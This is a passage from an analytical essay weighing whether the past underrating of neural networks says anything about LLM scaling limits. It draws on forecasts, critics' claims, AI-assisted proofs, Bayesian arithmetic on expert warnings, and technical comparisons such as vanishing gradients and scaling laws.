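The revenue forecast assumed that AI revenue would double every six months. At first, revenue ran ahead of the forecast. Microsoft reported an annual rate of $13 billion in January 2025, compared with the $10 billion forecast for early that year. But Fortune reported in "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating" (December 2026) that OpenAI's revenue was running at only about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. The forecast was still quite respectable, given that the industry's leaders had revenue of about $2 billion a year when it was made.

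Aschenbrenner's successful forecasts, however, are mostly about spending and hardware. They show that companies kept scaling, which they might have done even if the returns were poor. His central forecast was about capabilities. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and that date has not yet passed.

Kannegieter (2024), an early critic, objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that deep learning "hasn't crashed through every wall it's faced" and that Aschenbrenner had misrepresented its record. He wrote flatly that LLMs cannot reason. As evidence he cited the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles on which the best model then scored 43% and people averaged 84%. He also noted that GPT-4 never scored above 10% on arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits.

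The ARC gap closed in less than five months. François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation. A model can now solve the arithmetic problem by writing and running a short program, which doesn't make the network itself any better at multiplication. Aschenbrenner would count this as "unhobbling", though Marcus could count it as symbol manipulation.

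Kannegieter was more careful in his other points. He said that none of the obstacles was inherently unsolvable, but that overcoming them would take new tools and more time than Aschenbrenner allowed. Reasoning models, which were one such tool, began to appear only a month after his article. He also cited an estimate that good public training text could run out by about 2028, which is still possible.

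### What the proofs of 2026 settle

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

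This refutes many claims about what deep learning could never do. Nobody had mapped this territory beforehand, which Tsimenidis thought people would have to do. Generations of mathematicians had failed to find the answer, so the model could not have copied it from its training data or filled a small gap between known examples. If reasoning means reaching a new conclusion from premises by valid steps, an LLM can reason. Kannegieter could reply that he meant a kind of inner understanding that no output can demonstrate, but then the ARC scores he cited would not have been evidence either.

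Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). The proof is therefore weaker evidence about what a model can do without an expert's help.

Credit is harder to assign to either camp because Lean, the proof checker, is a symbolic program. Amodei's broad definition of scaling includes an objective that developers can keep training against, and Lean can supply one because it checks any number of attempts without human help. On that definition, a model that learned from Lean's feedback and then wrote a proof in Lean is a success for scaling. But an LLM paired with Lean is close to the mixed architecture that was Marcus's 2022 example of a paradigm shift, so on his definition the proof is a success for hybrid systems.

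Lean also meets the two requirements Marcus sets for symbol manipulation in Nautilus. It has symbols that stand for things, and it processes them with operations that apply to variables, as algebra does. But nearly all software meets these requirements, as Marcus says, so by this test an LLM that uses a spreadsheet is also a hybrid. Human mathematicians use Lean too, and no one concludes from this that they cannot reason without it.

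Two other results from the autumn help separate the contributions. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the models had the proof on October 18 and the Lean version a day later. In December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a long-standing question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version also passed computer checks.

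In both cases people could read the argument, and the symbolic program made them more certain of it. People depended on Lean far more for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody can read 17 million lines. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", confirmed both versions with his own computer checks. The case for calling these systems hybrids is therefore much stronger for the Riemann proof than for the five-page paper.

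Marcus has already claimed some credit for systems of this type. You On AI's *Gary Marcus*, an undated profile, reports his remark that systems with added reasoning steps and tools had "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI". The remark is fair about the tools but less so about the reasoning steps, which a model writes in ordinary language with the same network it uses for everything else. Marcus does not think hybrids would be enough for AGI. He told Communications of the ACM that combining LLMs with classical AI "might get us part of the way there".

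The new mathematics is weaker evidence against LeCun's position, because he had already treated programs and proofs as easier cases for LLMs. His main complaint concerns the physical world, and a theorem about prime numbers is not evidence for or against it.

### Research work and household chores

Three days before the Riemann proof, the research group Epoch AI published much less flattering results in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

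The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are failures of judgment in tasks where no program can detect the model's mistakes. Lean can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of times and keep what works, but a model writing a research report has to recognize for itself when the report is dull or its main result is buried.

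Epoch's results come from one small organization with its own standards, which a capable outsider might not meet at the first attempt either. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. Still, Aschenbrenner's forecast, which runs to the end of 2027, was about this kind of work, and the models were not yet doing it as well as the people they would replace.

Marcus set a different test in 2022 when he wrote that AI was "nowhere near" Rosey the Robot, a science-fiction cartoon housekeeper who understands a wide variety of requests and carries them out safely in real time. LeCun's 2026 remark that current systems are helpless in the physical world suggests that he sees little progress on this, but the remark was an opinion rather than a test result, and he is promoting a rival approach. Rosey's job would be a good test of both men's claims because it involves unfamiliar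 kitchens and mistakes that cannot be undone, such as dropping a plate. If a robot that ran on an LLM could do the job, LeCun would be wrong about the physical world, but Marcus could still ask how much of the robot's software was symbolic.

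## Why one remembered reversal is weak evidence

Hinton's years in the minority are now a standard part of the story of AI. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, the presenter Brooke Gladstone reminds him that everyone around him at Edinburgh in the 1970s thought his work on neural networks would fail. Radio programmes seldom invite researchers whose unpopular ideas never caught on, so the history that both camps draw on overrepresents unpopular ideas that later succeeded.

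Suppose researchers neglect 100 approaches and 5 eventually succeed. If all 5 successes become famous, along with 5 of the 95 failures, half of the famous cases are successes. Anyone who knows only those cases will overestimate a neglected approach's chance of success tenfold, at 50% instead of 5%.

### Five approaches that did not take over

- Cyc collected about 30 million common-sense statements in 40 years without becoming generally intelligent.
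- Fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "it is cold" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1, had its heyday in the 1980s and now helps to control washing machines and cameras.
- Genetic programming, which repeatedly alters a pool of programs and keeps the best, has become a component of some systems built around LLMs.
- Numenta's cortical models, which imitate columns of cells in the brain, can recognize household objects but are still at an early stage after twenty years.
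- Capsule networks, which Hinton hoped would improve on convolutional networks, never worked well on large collections of photographs.

Capsule networks are the most instructive comparison with the revival, because Hinton championed both and both passed the same early test. A unit in an ordinary network outputs a single number, whereas a capsule outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is in the picture, and its direction represents properties such as position and size. In 2017 Hinton and two colleagues built a capsule network that matched the best results on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits on which a convolutional network had set a record in 2003.

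Nobody has scaled up capsule networks successfully, according to Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*. The best capsule network classified 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly, while the leading transformers and convolutional networks classified about 90% correctly. Mitterreiter and his co-authors tested 121 designs and found that many capsules stopped responding during training. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, only about six in the fourth layer stayed active. Hinton recalled in KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Pioneer Geoff Hinton on his Latest Research* (2021) that "we thought it would be easy to get things working". Someone who saw only the digit results of 2003 and 2017 could not have told which design would later succeed with photographs.

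Cyc is a difficult case for both sides of the debate. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and predicted that once people had entered enough facts and rules, the program would learn by reading. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes a description of the project as an attempt to reach AGI "by scaling symbolic logic". Liu, in *Cyc*, says the project took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* is more favourable, and mentions that the CIA and Goldman Sachs asked for Cyc's help. But those who doubted that Cyc would become generally intelligent have been right so far. Skeptics who favour symbolic methods have to explain this failure, and advocates of scaling have to explain why their own reliance on scale is different. Advocates can answer that Lenat was scaling up hand-written knowledge, which Sutton argues against in his bitter lesson.

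Genetic programming is harder to judge. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an LLM writes the changes that programmers previously had to define in advance. A separate program tests the results, and the best ones are used in the next round. According to *AlphaEvolve*, one program found this way recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers. Performance dropped when the developers either removed the evolutionary part or used only a small LLM. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the system has since helped cut one kind of error in DNA analysis by 30%.

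The evolutionary search may deserve less credit than such results suggest. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined records from four similar systems and found that the most common change was adjusting numerical settings. About 30% of the lines of code the LLMs added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the search.

Numenta's story is unfinished, and the twenty years since its founding are not a long wait by the standard of neural networks. Jeff Hawkins co-founded the company in 2005 to work out how the neocortex functions, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*. In January 2025 Numenta moved its brain-based project to a nonprofit with a director and seven full-time employees, while the company worked on making transformers faster and cheaper to run. Later that year, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues published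 the first quantitative results in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) and called the system "nascent". The nonprofit plans to add new capabilities in 2026, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025).

### Why nobody has a full count

These five cases are all approaches that did not take over, so they do not give a success rate. Calculating one would require a list of every sidelined approach, and researchers have never agreed on such a list.

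Some approaches would be easy to miss. In the early 2000s many researchers worked on the Semantic Web, an effort to describe the content of web pages in a logical form that software agents could reason about. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) points out that this work grew out of symbolic AI, but that people typically do not class it as AI. They often call the same years an AI winter, a period of low funding and interest, as if little had been going on.

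It is also unclear when to judge whether an approach has succeeded or failed. A count made in 2005 would have included neural networks among the failures. According to *What comes after transformers?* (2024), spiking networks have existed for more than 25 years without matching the best results, but there is no rule for when to count them as a failure.

Whether fuzzy logic succeeded depends on what counts as success. Adnan Shaout, who has worked on it since the 1980s, recalls in the University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The enduring wisdom of fuzzy logic* (2020) that by the early 2000s people had concluded, "That's the limit." But fuzzy logic remained useful in consumer devices, and Shaout expects a comeback. *Fuzzy Theory in Computer Vision* (2025) found that research output on fuzzy methods in that field was still growing. Fuzzy logic has therefore done well as engineering, though it never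 became the leading approach to AI.

The success rate would also depend on how finely someone divides the field. Capsule networks could count as one entry on the list or a dozen, since researchers tried many variants. Splitting failures into more entries lowers the rate.

Both camps rely on a single example, but their arguments depend on how often such cases occur. Advocates need to know how often experts who doubt a method turn out to be wrong, counting those who doubted Cyc. For skeptics, the relevant figure is how often a leading method loses its place within a given time, which can't be calculated without including the methods that kept theirs.

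### What false alarms do to the odds

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that advocates are right about the record and experts have announced many walls that did not exist. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this should matter. Let the chance of a real wall be 0.30 before anyone comments. Prominent experts announce a wall with probability 0.9 if it is real and 0.6 if it is not. When they announce one, Bayes' theorem gives

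P(wall | announcement) = (0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.6) = 0.27/0.69 ≈ 0.39

When there is no wall, these experts warn of one more than half the time. Their warning is still evidence of a wall, because they are even more likely to warn when there is one. These rates are invented, and others would give different answers.

| Experts announce a wall if it is real | Experts announce a wall if it is not | Chance of a wall after an announcement |
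|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.22 |

If experts warn of a wall equally often whether or not one is real, their warnings carry no information and the chance of a wall stays at 0.30. A long record of false alarms can justify treating their warnings as uninformative. It lowers the chance below 0.30 only if experts warn less often when a wall is real than when it is not.

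A record that consists entirely of false alarms can't show how often experts foresee a real limit, because it contains no real limits. Experts might warn less often when a method is about to stall, perhaps because enthusiasm peaks just before then, but this record can't establish that.

Advocates who ignore experts' warnings also have to ignore the experts' silence. With the first pair of rates, the chance of a wall falls from 0.30 to 0.03/0.31, or about 0.10, if the experts say nothing. If experts are equally likely to announce a wall whether or not one exists, their silence leaves the chance at 0.30.

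Some evidence suggests that expert forecasts can be nearly uninformative. In *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, an announcement from the operations research society INFORMS, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green says that experts' unaided predictions about conflicts "are of little value in terms of accuracy". He was discussing disputes such as takeover battles and strikes, so the finding may not apply to technology. If it does, it applies equally to experts who predict that scaling will continue.

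### Repeated claims and repeated successes

The record of failed claims that deep learning had hit a wall also contains fewer independent errors than it appears to. Many of the claims came from the same few people, who applied the same argument to one line of models. Someone who believes that predicting text cannot lead to reasoning will say so about GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. If that belief is false, all three claims are wrong for the same reason and should count as one error.

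Statisticians have a standard adjustment for this. If each of n observations has the same correlation ρ with every other, then for estimating an average they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With an invented correlation of 0.8, ten wall claims are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.3, they are worth fewer than three.

Skeptics can make the same error when several experts announce a wall at once. With the rates used above, three independent announcements would raise the chance of a wall from 0.30 to 0.59. If all three experts are repeating one news report, the chance should rise only to 0.39.

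A long run of progress is itself evidence that the next generation of models will not stall, whatever anyone predicted. Suppose each new generation has the same unknown chance of stalling, and every value of that chance seems equally likely at the start. After n generations without a stall, the probability that the next one stalls is 1/(n + 2), which is 1/2 before the first generation and 1/10 after eight.

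This argument is weak because it assumes that the chance of hitting a wall stays the same. Driving 400 miles without stopping doesn't make a car less likely to run out of petrol in the next mile, and training text could run out in the same way. Uninterrupted progress is therefore better evidence against some kinds of wall than others.

Advocates should also avoid counting the same progress twice. The claims that deep learning would hit a wall failed because the models kept improving. Someone who has already lowered their estimate of the chance of a wall because of that improvement can use the failed claims as a reason to ignore the experts, but not as a reason to lower the estimate again.

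### Forecasting with several analogies

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether experts predict better when they compare cases systematically. They gave experts short, mostly disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes.

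Some experts used only their judgment. Others listed similar cases they knew of, rated each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and noted which possible outcome it matched. Green and Armstrong then took the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, whatever the expert expected. They gave the detailed results in a 2004 working paper with the same title.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
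| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who thought of only one analogy | 38% |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Experts who could offer only one analogy did slightly better than those who used none. Anyone who argues from the neural network revival alone is in a similar position. But the study covered only eight conflicts, the 60% figure comes from 23 forecasts, and experts who thought of several analogies may have been better forecasters anyway.

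Green and Armstrong suspected that people usually look for an analogy that supports their forecast and stop when they find one. They mention American officials who approved an oil refinery in Maine because a similar site at Milford Haven, in Britain, seemed safe, although it had not been operating long enough to show that. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

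Green and Armstrong advise listing as many cases as possible before considering how similar they are, then writing down the similarities and differences and rating each case. When they pooled all 210 analogies and simply chose the most common outcome for each conflict, accuracy was only 40%, so the similarity ratings seem to matter. For the neural network revival, those ratings depend on a comparison of technical features.

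### Which cases to count

Green and Armstrong also retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was designing a school course with a small team in Israel. The members expected to have a proposal ready in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

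Kahneman's colleague took similar teams as the reference class, the group of cases a forecaster uses to estimate how often something happens. He had known teams that failed as well as teams that finished. People forecasting the future of deep learning can choose among several reference classes, and their choice largely determines the forecast.

If the class is sidelined research programmes, most of the known cases stayed marginal or became components of something else. This is a reason to bet against any particular rival to LLMs, including LeCun's world models and Sutton's learning agents. It is a much weaker reason to bet on LLMs against all rivals together. If there were twenty independent rivals and each had a 5% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64%. (These numbers are invented too.)

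Skeptics do better if the reference class is dominant AI methods, since most earlier ones lost their lead. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, peaked at 17.42% of machine learning publications in the 1990s and now account for about 1.53%, according to *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (2023). Their share fell by a factor of about eleven, so if the field's total output has grown by more than that, researchers now publish more about expert systems than they did at the peak. The class is also very small, and its membership depends on whether a change of architecture counts as a new method.

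Advocates have the strongest case when they count only claims since 2012 that deep learning would hit a wall, because many of the claims that can be checked were wrong or premature. But this count leaves out claims that are still open, such as the forecast that training text will run out by about 2028. It also starts in the year deep learning took off, so it covers only a period when the method was doing well. The skeptics' record would look better if the count included similar claims about any AI method since the 1950s, such as the doubts about Cyc.

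## Technical features of the episode that do and do not carry over

The similarity ratings that Green and Armstrong recommend depend on which features a forecaster compares. A long list of resemblances can mislead, so philosophers have tried to work out which ones matter.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual terms for comparing two cases, which come from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of features the cases are known to share, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of features they may or may not share. The philosopher Mary Hesse put such comparisons in a table with one column per case. In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and concluded that they might be inhabited too. Life on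 a planet such as Mars was part of the neutral analogy, and Reid inferred it from the positive analogy, which included the shared orbit and rotation.

Some shared features are irrelevant to an analogy, so counting them is not enough to judge it. In 2010, Paul Bartha proposed two conditions for a good analogy. In the familiar case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the further feature that someone wants to carry over. The new case must also have no critical difference that would break that connection. For example, AlexNet and many of today's LLMs were trained on Nvidia chips, but the brand of chip had nothing to do with why experts underrated neural networks, so this similarity does not support the analogy.

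Advocates of scaling cite the episode because the experts' objections to neural networks did not hold up, while skeptics cite it because the leading method was displaced. Five technical features of the episode bear on one or both of these comparisons.

| Feature | In the episode | Now | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of obstacle | Partly true theorems about particular designs | Mostly observations and estimates about particular designs | Partly positive |
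| Unused resources | Networks had little data and computing power | LLMs are near the largest affordable scale | Mostly negative |
| Visible trends | A few curves that few people acted on | Many curves that guide investment | Positive, with better evidence now |
| Working results | Useful in a few narrow jobs | Strong in many kinds of work | Negative |
| Rival with a decisive result | Speech recognition in 2009, ImageNet in 2012 | None yet | Negative so far |

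### Obstacles that later designs avoided

Some of the old objections to neural networks were correct. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) argues that early AI methods faced real mathematical limits in what a model could represent, how easily it could be trained, and how much data it needed to guarantee accuracy. The paper does not claim that theorems caused the losses of confidence in AI, since money, hardware and the habits of research communities also mattered. Its history also covers the 1970s and 1980s, but two of its examples were current concerns in the 1990s.

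One is the vanishing gradient, which Sepp Hochreiter analysed in 1991 and Bengio and colleagues in 1994. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the weights and by the slope of the unit function. If this multiplication always shrinks the signal to at most a fraction c of its size, then in a network of L layers the first layer receives at most

c^(L−1)

of the original signal. Many early networks used an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 1/4. If the weights do not enlarge the signal, c is 1/4, and the first of ten layers receives at most four millionths of it. That layer would hardly learn at all.

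The theorem is still true, but researchers learned to build networks that do not meet its conditions. The simpler function in AlexNet, f(z) = max(0, z), has a slope of 1 when z is positive. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Bengio worked out how large the random starting weights should be for signals to keep their size. Later networks also added each layer's input to its output, which gave the error signal a path back without the repeated multiplication.

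The other example is the lack of a useful guarantee of accuracy, which won Vapnik his first bet with Jackel. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar give a rough calculation that, under standard theory, a network needs about 3,200 labelled examples per weight to guarantee that its error on new data is within five percentage points of its training error. LeNet-5, with 60,000 weights, would have needed 192 million examples. It was trained on only 60,000 examples, yet networks of this kind worked well enough for banks to use.

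Several current objections to LLMs are likewise objections to a particular design. GPT-4, for example, had trouble with long multiplication, which developers got around by letting models run short programs. LeCun's latest argument is also against one design, training on text alone. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports him saying that a typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, and that 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has received about as much data through sight alone.

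LeCun concluded that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. His arithmetic is right, but it compares the raw amount of data in what a child sees with the amount in text, and most of what a child sees repeats from one second to the next. Children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason. Even if the conclusion is true, it applies only to systems trained only on text, and developers can add images, video and practice, much as researchers in the 1980s added layers to the perceptron.

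The complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do is an observation with no theorem behind it, and it has persisted through every redesign since the 1990s. Researchers may yet find a way around the problem, but the history of the vanishing gradient gives little reason to expect that they will, because in that case they knew exactly which quantity was shrinking.

This feature therefore carries over in part. A true objection to one design is weak evidence against a field that can change the design, which helps advocates. But researchers overcame the vanishing gradient with new techniques as well as bigger computers, so the case does not support scaling with an unchanged method. Redesign also does not overcome every true obstacle. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar list the brittleness of hand-written rules among their barriers and name learning from data as the later remedy,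 so in that case the field overcame the obstacle by giving up the approach.

### How much room was left to grow

Before 2012, hardly anyone had tried a neural network with enough data and computing power to find out what it could do. Liu says networks in the mid-1980s had around 10,000 weights, and reprints a story from Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google. Norvig was a graduate student at Berkeley when Hinton visited in about 1981 and talked about neural networks. The students were excited and built one, which learned "exclusive or" and then something slightly harder. They then ran it on a real problem overnight and for another day, but it never settled on an answer, so they went back to knowledge-based systems. Norvig thinks a modern computer would probably have finished in five seconds.

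Branwen, the essayist who defended scaling in 2020, thinks the revival could not have come much earlier. In his account, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, written as gwern, a very general method does worst when computers are weak and data is scarce, because rival methods can make up for both by building in human knowledge. The general method then loses its funding, and its poor record makes any forecast of future success look like wishful thinking. It recovers only when hardware becomes so cheap that researchers with almost no money can make the many failed attempts that success requires.

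He concludes that neural networks could not have won in the 1970s. Even if researchers had invented backpropagation in the 1950s, they would have had almost no hardware to run it on. He says that residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, first appeared in the 1980s and had no effect.

The argument is persuasive on a scale of decades, but much less so on a scale of years. Branwen acknowledges that with the right techniques, researchers could have built impressive demonstrations on existing supercomputers "quite a few years ago", but those techniques were hard to find without long access to such machines. More funding in the late 1990s might have paid for some of that trial and error, and someone could have started to collect a dataset like ImageNet before 2007. If he is right about the larger point, the experts' doubts set the field back less than the usual story implies,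 because hardware would have held neural networks back anyway.

Spending on LLMs cannot grow again by as much as spending on neural networks has since 2012. AlexNet ran on graphics cards worth about $1,000, and by 2024 Amodei was describing models at a scale of $1 billion, a million times as much. Another millionfold increase would cost $1 quadrillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Even a thousandfold increase would bring the cost of one model to $1 trillion, about three times what four of the largest technology companies together planned to invest in 2025. Cheaper chips and more efficient methods can still increase what developers get for their money.

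The number of weights has grown too. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion, according to *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026), about 47,000 times as many as AlexNet. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed.

Text may be the tighter limit. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar cite a 2022 finding by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues that developers get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation by increasing model size and data in roughly equal proportion. A hundred times as much computation therefore requires about ten times as much text. Starting from 20 trillion tokens, that is 200 trillion, at least six times as much public text as LeCun thinks exists. Amodei's estimate is much higher, but it includes much repetitive or worthless text.

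Developers may have used practice much less fully. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* describes a model with 8 billion weights that learned to write programs that speed up calculations on GPUs. It trained on records of a compiler's search for faster code and on the results of running its own attempts. When asked to improve a given program, it produced a correct version that ran at least twice as fast 59% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-6 Astra, the best of six other models. This is one narrow skill that a computer can grade, but the result shows that small models can still gain a lot from the right training.

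The analogy is therefore negative for size and public text, and the difference is critical. Hesse's example was physicists who modelled heat as a flowing fluid. She thought the analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Unused computing power was just as central to the neural network revival. A network's failure on large photographs in 1998 was almost no evidence of how the method would do with a network a thousand times larger. When one of the largest LLMs anyone can afford makes a mistake, it is harder to argue that the method has not had a fair test. The analogy is neutral for practice, video and other experience, because nobody yet knows how far the gains from them will go.

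### Trends that people could have seen

Branwen was used to trusting trend graphs, and it bothered him that he could not remember one for neural networks. He asked which graph he should have believed in the 1990s, or why there wasn't one, though at least two candidates existed.

The first came from Bell Labs in 1993, in a paper called "Learning Curves: Asymptotic Values and Rate of Convergence". Its authors included Jackel and Vapnik, two years before they made their bets. Training a digit-reading network on 60,000 examples could take three weeks, so researchers compared designs on small samples and kept the winner. This was risky, because the best design on a small sample may not be the best on a large one. The paper proposed to fit a curve to the early results, in which the error after n training examples is roughly

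error = a + b/n^α

where a is the level the error approaches with unlimited data, and b and α determine how quickly it gets there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1/2, that a flexible network has a = 1% and b = 100%, and that a simpler model has a = 3% and b = 50%. With 400 examples, the simpler model's error is 5.5% and the network's is 6%, but with 10,000 examples, the simpler model's error is 3.5% and the network's is 2%. Researchers who compared methods on small datasets could easily have preferred the one that does worse with more data, and they could have used the curves to spot the mistake.

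But Branwen could not have predicted from the 1993 curves that larger networks would one day translate languages or write software. The curves showed how a network's error fell and then levelled off as it was given more data on a task like reading digits.

In a letter from late 2024, *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Andrew Ng recalls that small experiments at Stanford convinced him that larger neural networks would bring great progress. The most important result was a graph by Adam Coates and Honglak Lee that plotted accuracy against the number of features a model extracted from its input. For a range of models, the larger version was more accurate. Ng presented the graph at a meeting in 2010 and says it was the main reason he pushed to start Google Brain, the research team he later founded.

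Ng also recalls that around 2008 Bengio advised him to invent algorithms rather than bet on scaling. Bengio was one of the few people who had kept working on neural networks while they were out of favour, so doubts about scale came from the field's supporters as well as its opponents. This supports the advocates' claim that experts tend to underrate scale. But Bengio's advice had merit, because two years later he and Glorot published their rule for setting starting weights, one of the inventions that made it possible to train deep networks. Ng is also recalling a disagreement he won, and people whose methods stalled after equally encouraging small experiments have less reason to write about them.

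Ng had one diagram from a few small models, but today's trends are much better documented. A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, as cited by Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, found that a language model's loss falls as a power of the number of weights, with an exponent of about 0.076, and as a power of the amount of text, with an exponent of about 0.095. If nothing else limits the model, ten times as many weights cut the loss by about 16%, and ten times as much text cuts it by about 20%. Developers can now fit such a curve before they spend the money on a large model.

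Abilities improve less regularly with model size than the loss does, although some improve steadily. *The Endless Exam* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 69 mathematical construction problems, and the average quality of the answers rose with each increase in size. On 25 smaller problems, GPT-6 Astra's average score relative to the reference solutions also rose, from 0.87 to 1.06, as its reasoning effort increased.

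In other tests, size matters less than people might expect. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 3,076 medical questions. The larger model did better in nearly every pair, by 8.7 percentage points on average. But two of the smaller models differed by 24.4 points, more than the gap within any pair.

*When Does Bigger Help?* (2026) found an even less regular pattern in a task of sorting specialist terms into categories. Models with fewer than 9 billion weights scored under 9%, and clear improvement began only at 27 billion. Anyone extrapolating from the small models would have predicted failure. Yet on some of the tests the model with 27 billion weights beat one with 122 billion. The larger model uses only about 10 billion weights at a time, so which model counts as bigger can depend on whether one counts all the weights or only those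 in use.

Trends carry over, and the present evidence for them is stronger than anything available before 2012. Advocates therefore hardly need the episode to show that larger models will predict text better, because today's curves show this directly. The episode would be more useful if it showed which abilities come with a given loss, but neither the 1993 curves nor Ng's diagram predicted that.

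### How much already worked

Neural networks had some real successes before 2012, but experts found them easy to dismiss. In an interview that Liu reprints, Norvig's host recalls Daphne Koller, a machine learning researcher, telling him in about 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks but were too ad hoc to focus on. Norvig agreed that the work on digits had been overdone, and remembered researchers discussing what to change for "sample number 347", a single image. He said that in hindsight the results should have been taken as a sign that the approach was good, since it did better than the others.

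Sutton's objection that LLMs need specially built practice environments to learn Excel resembles the complaint about sample 347, because both suggest that success depends on special effort for each task. The critics of the digit readers were right about how much tuning went into them but wrong about the method. Their mistake is a reason to be careful with the complaint, but it does not answer Sutton's objection, since the later networks did need less tuning by hand.

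Neural networks now succeed on a much larger scale than they did during the revival. A digit reader that did well on 10,000 test images did not show whether the method could do anything else. LLMs write software, answer medical questions and have proved famous conjectures, so critics can no longer doubt that the approach works. People still disagree about what it will do next, and past results only partly settle that question. Epoch AI's tests of real research work show that a system can excel at one kind of task and still fall short at another.

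This difference weakens both historical arguments. Advocates have much better evidence for LLMs than the fact that people once underrated neural networks. Skeptics have to explain how a rival would replace LLMs at so many tasks at once, whereas the winning ImageNet entry of 2011 performed only one task, with enough room for improvement that its successor beat it by more than ten percentage points.

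### Whether a rival has had its ImageNet

The speech recognition result of 2009 and the ImageNet result of 2012 both came from tests that supporters of the older methods already accepted. Each test measured something people wanted computers to do, and neural networks won after specialists had spent years trying to improve the older methods. On ImageNet, the margin was also too large to attribute to luck.

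The closest thing to such a result for a rival to LLMs is *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), which appeared on October 29. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, wrote that LeCun may have proof that an LLM's size does not determine its quality, and quoted an influencer as saying "Yann LeCun was right". But Balestriero and LeCun's study measured something much narrower than quality.

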